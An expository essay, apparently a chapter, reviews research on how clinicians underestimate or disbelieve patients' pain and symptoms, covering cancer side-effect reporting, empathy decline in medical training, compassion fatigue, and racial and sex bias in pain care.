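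A stronger objection is that a doctor's 5 and a patient's 8 may mean the same thing, because people differ in what they imagine as "the worst pain imaginable". According to *Communicating and understanding pain*, an article on sickle cell disorder, clinicians may judge a patient's pain relative to what they have seen recently. A doctor coming straight from a burns unit could understand how a patient feels and still choose a lower number. Paired ratings cannot rule this out. The problem is smaller for symptoms that either happened or didn't, such as vomiting.

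### Side effects that doctors leave out

Cancer trials provide many such comparisons, because doctors record side effects and patients often fill in questionnaires too. Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment*, used three trials with 1,090 breast and lung cancer patients in Italy and Canada. At the end of each treatment cycle, the doctors completed a form that already listed the side effects, and they were supposed to record even the mildest. The patients rated each side effect "not at all", "a little", "quite a bit" or "very much". Di Maio and colleagues counted a side effect as missed if the patient reported it at least once in the first three cycles and the doctor never recorded it.

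The table's last two columns give sensitivity and threshold, calculated from the counts with the earlier formulas, taking the patient's answer as the truth.

| Side effect | Missed | Missed when the patient said "very much" | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of appetite | 74% | 50% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Constipation | 69% | 44% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hair loss | 65% | 43% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
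| Diarrhoea | 51% | 24% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Vomiting | 47% | 13% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Nausea | 41% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Hair loss is the most revealing symptom in the table because a doctor can see it without having to imagine what the patient feels. Doctors recorded it for only 15 of the 534 patients who had not reported it, so they could tell patients apart better on hair loss than on any other symptom in the table. Yet they left it out for 360 of the 552 patients who reported it. Some of those patients may have lost too little hair for anyone to notice, but that can't explain why doctors left it out for 43% of the patients who said "very much". Most likely the doctors saw it and didn't think it worth writing down. Di Maio and colleagues suggest that doctors pay less attention to side effects that would not change the treatment, and may skip the ones they fully expect. This is a high threshold for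 recording symptoms rather than a failure to understand them, and empathy training might not change it.

The doctors seem to have done worse with appetite loss. They were poor at distinguishing patients who had it from those who didn't, and they recorded few cases, though some may have attributed it to the cancer rather than the drugs. The questionnaires asked only about the previous week, whereas the doctors reported on the whole cycle of three or four weeks. Some of the vomiting that only doctors recorded probably happened before that week, so the true sensitivities are likely to be somewhat higher than those in the table. The longer period should also have led doctors to record more cases than patients reported, but they recorded fewer for every symptom.

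Researchers usually summarise this kind of agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which doctors and patients agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. They agreed about appetite loss in 51% of cases. Because patients reported it often and doctors rarely, the agreement expected by chance was 42%, so κ is (0.51 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.15, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

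Filis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer*, found similarly low figures among 1,566 women in Sweden, Germany and Austria. Doctors underrated nausea and vomiting less often at the end of treatment than in the middle, but underrated pain, fatigue and diarrhoea more often. The disagreement was less one-sided than it appears from the summary figures. Filis and colleagues put overestimation below 5% of observations, but in one of their tables, for one treatment group halfway through treatment, 14% of cases had pain recorded by the doctor but not reported by the patient, and 22% had pain reported by the patient but not recorded by the doctor.

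A more recent comparison gives little sign that practice has improved since that trial, which enrolled women between 2007 and 2011. In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* (2026), 70% of all the patients reported joint pain that their doctors had not reported. The figure was 67.5% for fatigue and 13% for vomiting. Workload may be part of the reason. *The impact of systematic assessment for adverse events on unscheduled hospital utilization* cites a study of 604 breast cancer patients in which patients and clinicians disagreed more at hospitals that had enrolled more patients.

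These omissions also affect what other patients read on drug labels. In *The Missing Patient Voice in Drug-Safety Reporting*, the oncologist Basch (2010) pointed out that the list of side effects on an American drug label is based almost entirely on clinicians' impressions. In the labels he examined, between 38% and 54% of the listed effects, depending on the disease, were symptoms that patients could have reported themselves. The American drug regulator was inconsistent about this. If a company wanted to advertise that its drug relieved breathlessness, for example, the regulator expected patients to rate the symptom themselves, but if the company suspected that the drug caused breathlessness, the usual practice was to ask the doctors.

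Doctors' reports are still useful. In ESMO's *Clinical trial toxicity reporting by investigators may not reflect patients viewpoint*, the oncologist Karin Jordan described one view that patients are right by definition, since nobody else can know their experience, and another that clinicians are right because training gives them an objective perspective. Basch and his colleagues had already tested both kinds of report against what happened to the patients. The patients' reports followed their day-to-day health more closely, while the clinicians' reports better predicted emergency visits and death. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Cancer Patients and Doctors Report Drug Side Effects Differently* concludes that using both gives a fuller picture. The results fit the distinction between knowing general patterns and knowing one person's present state, since a doctor who grades a symptom as serious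 may be partly predicting where it will lead, while the patient is reporting how she feels.

### What patients want

An accurate pain score isn't enough to decide what to do about the pain. After hearing a patient's score, the palliative physicians interviewed in 2026 often asked whether the patient wanted relief at all, since some people would rather be sore than drowsy. Doctors who don't ask can misjudge what the patient wants.

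Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis*, argue that getting a patient's preferences wrong is as much a misdiagnosis as getting the disease wrong. They cite a comparison in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would rate living as long as possible as a top priority, and 59% did. The misdiagnosis is silent because nothing reveals it. A pathologist will notice if a surgeon removes a healthy appendix, but a woman who has an operation she would have refused, had she known of the alternative, may go home grateful, which suggests to her doctor that the operation was the right choice.

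When patients can no longer speak, their families are an imperfect guide to what they would want. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, and the person who would decide for them tried to predict the answer. Over 2,595 such pairs, the predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Relatives whom the patient had chosen for the role did no better than others, which led Shalowitz's group to propose a statistical predictor as an aid. Doctors have generally done no better than relatives, so even a professional who has watched hundreds of families make such decisions cannot reliably predict what a particular patient would choose.

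### Asking and imagining

People who misjudge others are often advised to put themselves in the other person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They told some participants to imagine being the other person and gave others no such instruction. The participants then tried to read emotions from faces and postures, spot lies and fake smiles, or predict what their partners would enjoy. When the researchers described eight of these tests to 336 other people, about two thirds expected the instruction to help.

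Trying to imagine another person's point of view did not consistently help, and overall it slightly reduced accuracy, while occasionally making people more confident. Eyal and colleagues found that it made people rely less on their own point of view, but what people used instead was no more accurate. When partners have similar tastes, each can guess well by assuming the other likes the same things, and trying to see things as the other does leads them away from that assumption. In a final experiment, people who could find out the other person's views in conversation became more accurate, while people who tried to imagine those views did not.

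None of these tasks involved severe illness or clinicians judging patients. Still, the results give little reason to hope that doctors who habitually underestimate pain will correct this by trying harder to imagine it, because they will draw on what they already believe. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later article by Epley and Eyal, adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method, so doctors may feel just as insightful when they are wrong.

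Asking has limits too. In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, relatives who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient beforehand predicted those preferences no better than relatives who hadn't. The two findings are compatible if people mainly learn about the specific things they discuss. For example, a father may have told his daughter that he didn't want to be a burden, but not whether he would accept a feeding tube for a month after a stroke.

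Doctors can also leave symptoms out of the medical record after patients have reported them on a form. *Impact of adoption of patient-reported outcomes in clinical practice* (2020) compared cancer patients who filled in a paper questionnaire about their symptoms before each visit with patients who had ordinary visits. Nobody told the doctors what to do with the forms. Doctors failed to record 60% of patient-reported pain at ordinary visits and 42% with the questionnaire. For diarrhoea, the figures were 83% and 50%. Even with the questionnaire, doctors did not record 64% of patient-reported fatigue.

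Basch and colleagues tested a system that alerted nurses when patients reported severe or worsening symptoms. In their randomised trial of 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced cancer, one group regularly reported 12 common symptoms by computer and the other had usual care. According to *Remote Oncology Care*, quality of life had improved after six months for 34% of the reporting group and 18% of the usual-care group. The reporting group also stayed on chemotherapy about two months longer, and fewer of them went to an emergency department (34% against 41%). In the survival results, published in 2017, the reporting group lived for a median of 31.2 months and the usual-care group for 26.0.

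Other studies appear to support the five-month gain, which would be impressive even for a new drug, but the evidence is limited. *Additional Value of Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring in Cancer Care*, a 2021 systematic review, covered six publications on survival, and five reported a benefit. However, one of the six reanalysed earlier data, and the 2017 result came from a single cancer centre, in a trial whose main aim was to improve quality of life. *Impact of Remote Symptom Monitoring With Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2023), a Texas study, found about a third fewer hospital admissions, emergency visits and deaths combined among patients who reported symptoms remotely. But its comparison group was matched rather than randomised, and people who sign up to report their symptoms every week may differ from those who don't in ways that matching misses.

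Basch and colleagues then ran a larger trial, PRO-TECT, with 1,191 patients at 52 community cancer practices in the United States. They randomized whole practices so that a doctor would not treat some patients with the system and others without it. Patients who reported their symptoms each week kept their physical function and quality of life for longer than patients who had usual care, and their symptoms were better controlled. In the final results, published in 2025, they did not live significantly longer.

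## What do years of exposure to suffering do to clinicians?

Clinicians usually rate pain lower than their patients do, and some evidence suggests that the gap widens over a career. If it does, exposure to suffering might be making clinicians less sensitive to other people's pain, or it might only be raising their threshold for calling something pain.

### Judging pain after seeing a lot of it

In 2004 the psychologist Kenneth Prkachin and two colleagues ran an experiment that could separate these explanations. They showed people short video clips of patients with shoulder pain, some showing moderate pain and others none, and asked whether each clip showed pain. The researchers had sorted the clips by measuring the facial movements that go with pain, so the sorting didn't depend on anyone's account of the pain. One group of viewers saw only these clips, while the others watched one, five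 or ten clips of strong pain before each judgement.

*Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers* (Prkachin, Solomon and Ross, 2007) reports that the more strong pain people had just seen in clips, the less willing they were to say that a face showed pain. The clips had no effect on how well people could tell faces that showed pain from faces that did not.

A clinician with a higher threshold misses more pain, as an invented example shows. A nurse looks at 100 faces in pain and 100 faces without pain. Her sensitivity is 2, meaning the average face in pain looks two standard deviations more pained to her than the average face without it. At first she says "pain" for any face more than 1.0 standard deviation above the pain-free average. She detects 84% of the faces in pain and raises false alarms on 16% of the others. After some months in a trauma unit, her threshold has risen to 1.5.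 She now detects 69% of the faces in pain, and her false alarms have fallen to 7%. (The earlier formula for *c* measures from the midpoint between the two averages, which makes these thresholds 0 and 0.5.) She can still tell pain from its absence as well as before, but she overlooks 31 people in pain instead of 16. If her colleagues notice only the false alarms, they will think her judgement has improved.

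Exposure also seems to lower people's estimates of how much pain someone is in. In *Repeated exposure to others’ pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation*, Grégoire, Coll and colleagues (2016) showed healthy volunteers either faces in intense pain or neutral faces, and those who had seen the faces in pain gave lower estimates afterwards. In a second experiment, frightened faces appeared to have a similar effect, so the cause may be strong negative emotion in general, but the volunteers who saw frightened faces did not differ reliably from those who saw neutral ones.

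These experiments don't show that the change lasts. A doctor's threshold might rise during a shift on a burns unit and fall again over a weekend. Researchers have mostly studied long-term effects by comparing clinicians who have practised for different lengths of time.

*Physician experience is associated with greater underestimation of patient pain* (2020) compared how 20 gynaecologists in Israel and 92 of their patients rated the pain of procedures the patients had undergone. The patients' ratings averaged 5.5 and the doctors' 4.9. The gap was largest, at about 1.5 points, among the doctors who had done the most procedures. Male doctors also underestimated the pain more than female doctors did. With only 20 doctors in the study, the most experienced group may have been a handful of people whose individual habits explain the larger gap. The doctors were also causing the pain they judged,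 which gave them a reason to think it mild.

A much larger survey found a much smaller effect. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, Gleichgerrcht and Decety (2014) had 1,199 South American physicians watch 12 clips of people in pain and rate how intense it was. Those with more years of practice gave lower ratings, but the difference was only 0.16 of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen doctor from the less experienced half of the sample would give a higher rating than one from the more experienced half about 55% of the time. Adjusting for age hardly changed the result, but the average ages of the two halves were 36 and 56, and adjustment can do little to separate the effects of age and experience when the two are so closely linked.

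Another result from the survey counts against the idea that exposure alone dulls judgement. Gleichgerrcht and Decety asked a group of the physicians to sort specialties by how emotionally exhausting they were. Oncologists, surgeons, psychiatrists and emergency doctors, whose work their colleagues considered the most exhausting, rated the pain in the clips as high as dermatologists and pathologists did.

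Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues (2021), in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, asked 90 Swiss medical students and 30 people outside medicine to rate the pain in videos of faces. Students in their first two years gave higher ratings than both the outsiders and the students in their last two years, and those two groups gave about the same ratings. If individual students change in this way, medical school may simply wear away a beginner's alertness and leave people where they would have been anyway. The study can't establish this, because it compared different students in different years instead of following the same students over time. The videos also showed actors pretending that a noise hurt them.

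In a second experiment by the same group, final-year students and outsiders again gave similar ratings, but brain scans showed weaker responses to pained faces in the students. The difference appeared in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions that respond both to a person's own pain and to the sight of someone else's. Dirupo and colleagues advise against calling this a loss of empathy, partly because only about 30% of the studies that looked for a link between these responses and people's empathy scores had found one.

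Older studies of experience also had mixed results. In one, experienced nurses tended to underestimate burn patients' pain, while inexperienced nurses tended to overestimate it. Prkachin, Solomon and Ross list four others in which experience made no difference.

The kind of exposure may matter more than the amount. In *Does Experience Influence Judgements of Pain Behaviour?*, Prkachin, Solomon and colleagues (2001) showed videos of shoulder patients to physiotherapists and occupational therapists, people with a family history of chronic pain, and people with little experience of either kind. The therapists rated the pain lower than the inexperienced viewers did. Those with a family history rated it higher than those without, though still lower than the patients themselves did. Someone who lives with a person in pain may see it every day for years, but she sees only that person's pain and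 soon learns from them when she has misjudged it. A therapist sees many people briefly, can compare each with worse cases, and often has to make them do things that hurt.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that seeing strong pain raises the threshold for a while, but the evidence for a permanent change over a career is weak. None of these studies followed the same clinicians from their first year of practice to their thirtieth.

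### Do medical students lose empathy?

Researchers who follow medical students over several years have usually measured what the students say about their own empathy, not how well they judge patients. In the best-known study, *The devil is in the third year* (2009), Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues gave 456 students at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia the same questionnaire on the day they arrived and at the end of each of the four years. Scores held steady for two years, fell at the end of the third and stayed down until graduation. The drop was alarming because the third year was when the students moved from lectures to patients.

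In *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons* (2011), Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found none in which empathy rose overall. Nine of the 11 studies of students reported a significant fall, as did all seven studies of residents, who are qualified doctors still in training. Neumann and colleagues suggest that contact with illness and death makes trainees feel vulnerable, so they protect themselves by thinking about organs and test results instead of people. But the review gives at least as much weight to other sources of distress, such as long hours, lack of sleep, time away from family and humiliation by senior staff. Students may therefore lose empathy because of how hospitals treat them rather than how much suffering they see.

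A year before that review, Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* that there was very little decline to explain. They converted the scores from 11 studies back to the five-, seven- or nine-point scales on which students had marked their answers. The average fall from the start of training to the end was 0.2 of a point. Adding up the answers to many questions makes such a change look bigger. On the 20-item Jefferson questionnaire, a student whose answers fall by 0.2 on average loses four points from her total.

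Colliver and colleagues also pointed out that many students stopped answering. In the four studies that reported response rates by year, the rate dropped by an average of about 26 percentage points between the start and the end. The scores can't show whether the missing students were burnt out, which would make the true fall in empathy larger than it looked, or were still empathic but tired of answering the same questions, which would make it smaller.

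The point about response rates is stronger than the point about size. Whether a change is large depends on how much people's scores differ, and dividing by the number of questions hides this. In *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), scores on the student version of the Jefferson questionnaire fell by 11.6 points between the first and fifth years at Fudan University in Shanghai. That is only about 0.6 of a point per question, but it is nearly one standard deviation, enough to move an average student to roughly the bottom sixth of the group.

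Because Li and colleagues adjusted for age, the Fudan figure compares first-year and fifth-year students of the same age. But students get older as they train, and in the model older students scored higher than younger ones in the same year of study. A student who was 19 in the first year and 23 in the fifth loses 11.6 points for training and gains 12.3 for age, so the model predicts almost no change in her score. For a student who was 18 and is now 22, it predicts a fall of about six points. The results also rest on 104 students, about half of those who took part.

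Later reviews have not settled whether empathy declines during medical school. *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy* (Andersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) covers 30 newer studies. Fourteen found lower empathy in later years, and the other 16 found higher, unchanged or mixed scores. Li and colleagues counted about 60 studies from several reviews, of which 27 found a fall, 20 found no change and 13 found a rise. But among the 13 studies that followed the same students over time, 10 found a fall and only one found a rise. Those studies deserve more weight than comparisons between different year groups, so the idea of a decline has support beyond the one college in Philadelphia.

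The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Lausanne. *Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays*, published in 2025, used 3,224 questionnaires from 1,667 students across all six years of the course. Scores on the Jefferson questionnaire rose until the fourth year and then levelled off. Cognitive and affective empathy, measured with a different questionnaire, also rose slightly. Scores improved steadily on a test in which students watched 42 clips of actors and chose which of 14 emotions each one was expressing. Some of that improvement may have come from repeating the test, and only about half the eligible students answered in each round. Still, none of the five measures showed a marked decline, and at least one ought to have if empathy had fallen sharply.

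Differences between the schools may explain part of the disagreement. Lausanne teaches communication throughout the course. Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues (2025), in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, found a rise at a Spanish school that had added empathy workshops to its clinical years. *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* followed 493 students at an American school where students meet patients early, and their empathy scores were no lower at the end than at the beginning. If contact with suffering alone reduced empathy, students who meet patients sooner should lose more of it.

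All this depends on clinicians rating their own empathy accurately, and there is good reason to doubt that they can. *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* compared 51 physicians' ratings of themselves with ratings from 945 patients and found no significant correlation in the total scores. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients’ assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* found nearly the same with 86 trainees and 566 patients in Brazil. The one exception was a weak correlation of 0.24 between the compassionate care section of the trainees' questionnaire and one of the two patient scales.

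Self-ratings can even move in the opposite direction from behaviour. Andersen and colleagues describe an American study by Chen's group in which third-year students rated their own empathy lower than second-years did, but observers gave the third-years higher marks in a practical examination. A student who has just begun to look after patients may discover how hard it is to understand them and rate herself lower even as she improves. Colliver and colleagues similarly suggest that trainees may mistake feeling unprepared for a loss of empathy. So a fall in these scores could mean that students care less, are exhausted, or see themselves more realistically, and the questionnaires can't show which.

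### What is compassion fatigue?

Clinicians who feel they have stopped caring often say they have compassion fatigue. Carla Joinson introduced the phrase to nursing in a 1992 article about the toll of the work on emergency nurses. Three years later the psychologist Charles Figley, who had studied trauma, used it more narrowly. He had noticed that people who treated traumatised patients could develop nightmares, intrusive images and jumpiness much like the patients' own. The technical name for this was secondary traumatic stress, but Figley thought clinicians would find "compassion fatigue" less stigmatising.

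Two related terms were already in use. *Burnout* is a state of exhaustion, cynicism towards the people one serves and a sense of achieving little. It can happen in a job that involves no suffering, such as answering complaints for a phone company. *Vicarious trauma*, a term that the psychologists Lisa McCann and Laurie Anne Pearlman introduced in 1990, is a lasting change in what a listener believes about the world. A therapist who has heard many accounts of child abuse may stop trusting any babysitter, even though she sleeps well and enjoys her work. Of these conditions, vicarious trauma has the most to do with secondhand knowledge, because what other people tell the therapist changes her beliefs. Her new beliefs may be less accurate than her old ones, since people who were never abused don't come to tell her so.

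Research tends not to separate these conditions clearly. The questionnaire that Gleichgerrcht and Decety gave their physicians, one of the most widely used, treats burnout and secondary traumatic stress as the two components of compassion fatigue. A doctor worn down by paperwork can therefore score high on one component of compassion fatigue without having felt compassion for anyone.

Shane Sinclair, who studies compassion in health care at the University of Calgary, reviewed the research on compassion fatigue with colleagues in 2017 and concluded that the concept had serious problems. The term suggests that each clinician has a limited supply of compassion and uses some of it on every patient, but researchers had rarely measured compassion, so they had not shown that it ran out. Sinclair and colleagues thought that much of what was called compassion fatigue was ordinary occupational stress.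 If so, the remedy for clinicians worn out by understaffing is for the hospital to hire more nurses, not for clinicians to ration their compassion.

The survey of 1,199 physicians gives Sinclair some support. Doctors in the most emotionally exhausting specialties did not score significantly higher on burnout or secondary traumatic stress than doctors in the least exhausting ones. Self-selection may hide an effect, because people who can't bear oncology may choose dermatology instead. But the correlations between doctors' compassion fatigue and their ratings of the pain in the clips were also almost exactly zero, so compassion fatigue doesn't seem to be what raises clinicians' thresholds for pain.

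The neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki accept that contact with suffering can exhaust people, but they think "compassion fatigue" is the wrong name for this. In their view, self-centred distress wears people out, while concern for the other person, which they call *compassion*, does not. They would therefore call it "empathic distress fatigue".

Klimecki, Singer and colleagues tested part of this with volunteers who watched films of people suffering. After training in sharing the feelings of others, the volunteers felt worse when they watched. They then trained in compassion, using exercises drawn from Buddhist meditation to extend goodwill to other people. Their negative feelings subsided and they reported more positive ones, though the films still showed people in distress. The training took days and the volunteers weren't clinicians, so the experiment can't show that compassion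 protects a nurse over twenty years.

Gleichgerrcht and Decety's earlier analysis of the same group of physicians fits this view. Doctors who tended to become distressed by other people's emotions had more compassion fatigue, while those who tended to feel concern for others did not. Questionnaires about distress and burnout both ask people how bad they feel, which would produce some correlation whatever the cause. But that overlap wouldn't explain why concern had no such link, as it should if caring itself exhausts people.

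Experience does not seem to reduce distress. In the 2014 survey, the more experienced physicians rated the pain slightly lower than their juniors did but found the clips just as upsetting. This differs from the popular picture of the hardened old doctor who sees the pain and feels nothing.

### The case for some detachment

A nurse who changes the dressing on a severe burn has to hurt the patient, and she will do it badly if her hands shake. Prkachin and colleagues note that clinicians often describe becoming "numb" as they learn their skills, and they suggest that rating pain a little low may be part of what allows them to work. Patients might also benefit, since a physiotherapist who treats every wince as an emergency may teach someone with back pain to stay in bed when he would recover faster by moving.

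Numbing of this kind may be limited to work. Cheng, Chen and Decety (2017), in *How Situational Context Impacts Empathic Responses and Brain Activation Patterns*, showed 100 nurses in Taiwan photographs of injured hands and feet, and asked them to imagine the injured person either in a hospital or at home. Nurses with longer service found the injuries less unpleasant and less arousing when they imagined a hospital, but length of service made no difference when they imagined a home. The longer-serving nurses also reported less depersonalisation (the tendency to treat patients as objects) and a greater sense of accomplishment. These results show that a nurse can react less to injuries on the ward without becoming cold towards patients or indifferent to pain elsewhere. Nurses who became callous or miserable may have left the job before anyone could study them, so the results are not evidence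 that the work makes people kinder.

Evidence that detachment helps patients is thinner. Prkachin and colleagues describe a study of older women with osteoarthritis. Women whose rheumatologist underestimated their pain felt more positive and more confident of managing, while those whose husband underestimated it tended to be more depressed. Perhaps women want sympathy from a husband and reassurance from a doctor. Women who were coping well may also have shown the doctor less pain, which would explain the doctor's low rating.

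In another study they describe, patients with back pain improved more over four weeks of physiotherapy if the physiotherapist had underestimated their pain at the start. Regression to the mean could explain this, because patients who rated their pain unusually high that day were more likely to count as underestimated, and their later ratings would tend to be lower regardless of treatment.

The evidence on cancer pain suggests the opposite. Patients received much poorer pain treatment when they and their doctors disagreed about how bad the pain was. Someone with a tumour in the spine needs drugs, whereas someone with a strained back may do well with a doctor who makes light of it.

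Patients may also care more about whether a doctor is respectful and attentive than about whether the doctor is empathic, according to an argument for "etiquette-based medicine" quoted by Colliver and colleagues. A detached doctor can sit down, ask how bad the pain is and write down the answer. But many doctors do not respond even when patients tell them how they feel. Gleichgerrcht and Decety cite an analysis of conversations between physicians and people with lung cancer, in which the patients expressed or hinted at an emotion 384 times. The physicians responded with empathy 39 times, and otherwise mostly went back to medical questions.

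## Why are patients' accounts discounted?

A clinician who asks the right question may still not believe the answer. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker named one form of this *testimonial injustice*, which happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. A doctor who disbelieves a patient's report of pain because she is a woman wrongs her and loses information he needs. According to *Medical misogyny*, a 2026 paper on women's health care in Britain, a clinician can also commit this injustice when he doesn't ask for a patient's view because he assumes it would be worthless.

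Fricker's companion idea, *hermeneutical injustice*, concerns experiences for which people lack shared concepts. Her example is sexual harassment. Before anyone had that concept, a woman whose boss kept touching her might have known something was wrong but struggled to explain it to others, or even to herself. Her boss lacked the concept too, but he benefited from the gap. Fricker calls this an injustice because such gaps persist when prejudice keeps some groups from helping to shape the concepts everyone uses.

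### What ill people know and why it doesn't count

The philosophers Ian James Kidd and Havi Carel apply both ideas to people with chronic physical illnesses. In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (2016), they accept that a doctor usually understands the disease better than the patient does. But the patient has authority about living with it, including how her body now feels and what troubles her most. Incontinence, for example, may be medically minor but still the worst part of her day.

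Stereotypes lower a patient's credibility. People often imagine that ill people are confused, too frightened of death to think straight, or too absorbed in their illness to describe it accurately. Kidd and Carel mention "the moaner" and "the drama queen". A doctor who has absorbed such a stereotype can explain away almost anything a patient says. If she is upset, she fits the stereotype. He may discount even a calm, precise account by assuming that she is having a good day.

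Even a doctor without these prejudices works with short appointments and standard protocols. The forms have space for symptoms and side effects but not for what the illness has done to the patient's life. Kidd and Carel complain that Britain's "friends and family test" reduced patients' experiences to one yes-or-no question. Committees that write clinical guidelines tend not to accept personal accounts as evidence, because such accounts are hard to quantify. Kidd and Carel call this hermeneutical injustice, though of a different kind from Fricker's example. They think ill people can mostly make sense of their own experience, but health professionals don't treat that understanding as knowledge.

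Patients who expect disbelief may stop talking. Kidd and Carel quote a woman who, just after her cervix was examined, had to sit in a gown that didn't close while the consultant told her she needed an operation. She was too panicky to take it in, and she said nothing. The consultant may well have thought she had no questions.

Kidd and Carel also cite a 1984 study of 74 medical appointments, in which doctors first interrupted after an average of 18 seconds and let only 17 patients finish their opening statement. They take this as a sign that doctors presume patients have little to contribute. But doctors in a hurry may also interrupt patients they believe. To show that prejudice is the cause, researchers need to compare how clinicians treat different people who give the same account or show the same pain.

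### Whose pain do clinicians doubt?

Amanda Williams, a psychologist at University College London, describes an experiment in IASP's *Expressing pain*. She and her colleagues showed British pain doctors and medical students short videos of real patients' faces during a painful movement. They chose faces that showed equal pain but differed in how trustworthy a panel had rated them. The viewers rated women's pain almost one point out of ten lower than men's, and recommended fewer painkillers and more psychological treatment for women.

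Most of that difference came from the women who looked untrustworthy. The viewers treated trustworthy-looking women almost as they treated men. The more they suspected a woman of exaggerating, the less pain they thought she had, but suspecting a man of exaggerating did not lower their estimate of his pain. Williams cautions that this last pattern needs further testing. The effect of a trustworthy face is uncertain too, since participants in *Learning to Unveil*, a 2026 study, rated untrustworthy-looking faces as being in slightly more pain.

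*International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* (Wilford, Mena-Iturriaga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 3,694 clinicians. Clinicians tended to see women's pain as more exaggerated, more emotional and less urgent, although clinicians in one study found women credible. Only two of the studies used real patients. The rest used written cases, sometimes with pictures or videos. These let researchers change only the patient's sex, but they can't show what clinicians do on a ward.

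Guzikevits and colleagues examined the discharge notes of 21,851 emergency patients with pain in Israel and the United States in *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024). King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men* (2024) reports that 38% of women and 47% of men in Israel were prescribed pain relief, as were 26% of women and 31% of men in the United States. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' own pain scores, and both female and male doctors prescribed pain relief to women less often. In a separate experiment, 109 nurses who read descriptions of patients judged women's pain to be less intense than men's.

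*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a German study of 106,888 air rescue cases, suggests that part of such gaps has other causes. Men and women both rated their pain at 4.94 on average, but 57.1% of men and 50.0% of women received opioids. However, more of the men had injuries, and their condition was more serious on average. After adjustment for these differences and for age, women's odds of receiving an opioid were about 10% lower than men's, a gap of roughly 2.5 percentage points instead of 7. Women's pain had also fallen about as much as men's by the end of the flight. The difference in treatment looks real but modest, and disbelief is only one possible reason for it. A doctor may also believe a woman's score but withhold an opioid because he worries more about its side effects in women.

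Some clinicians misjudge Black patients' pain because they have learned false generalisations about Black people's bodies. In a survey of 222 white American medical students and residents, 40% of the first- and second-year students believed that Black people have thicker skin, according to Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*. According to the summary in *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, about half of the trainees held false beliefs of this sort, and they rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended worse treatment. The others rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in treatment.

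### Doubt in the medical record

Clinicians sometimes record their doubts about a patient's account in their notes. Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice*, first read 600 notes from an American clinic and identified three signs of disbelief. Doctors put a patient's words in quotation marks (she had a "reaction" to a drug), used verbs such as "claims" and "insists", or reported symptoms as hearsay, writing "she says she has a headache" instead of "she has a headache". The researchers then searched the rest of the clinic's notes by computer, for a full sample of 9,251 notes by 165 physicians about 3,374 patients. Notes about Black patients had 48% higher odds of containing a quotation than notes about white patients, and 25% higher odds of containing a doubting word. They also used more hearsay phrasing. Notes about women had 22% higher odds of containing a quotation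 than notes about men, but did not differ on the other two signs.

All three habits can be innocent. A doctor may, for example, quote a patient to preserve her exact words. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Physicians More Likely to Doubt Black Patients*, Saha accepts this but asks why innocent habits would vary with a patient's race.

In a later study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025), Beach, Harrigian and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out quotations and hearsay. They searched 13 million notes for more explicit terms, such as "malingering" and "poor historian", medical jargon for a patient who gives an unreliable account. Their program distinguished "he insists he has stopped drinking", which casts doubt, from "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which doesn't. Language casting doubt was rare, appearing in 1.1% of notes about Black patients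 and 0.7% of notes about white patients, by the study's counts. After adjustment for age, insurance, addiction, severe mental illness and other factors, the odds were still 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients. They were 15% lower for Asian patients, so clinicians do not doubt every minority more.

Only the terms for drug-seeking appeared less often in notes about Black patients. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians know this stereotype and avoid the words. If so, clinicians can learn to write more carefully without becoming more willing to believe their patients.

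None of these records shows which patients were telling the truth, and Beach and colleagues say that a doctor who uses one of these words is not necessarily biased. They also note that a doctor may call a patient a "poor historian" when it was the doctor who failed to get a clear history. The label can still do harm, because the next clinician to read it may not bother to ask the patient.

### The pain of having an IUD fitted

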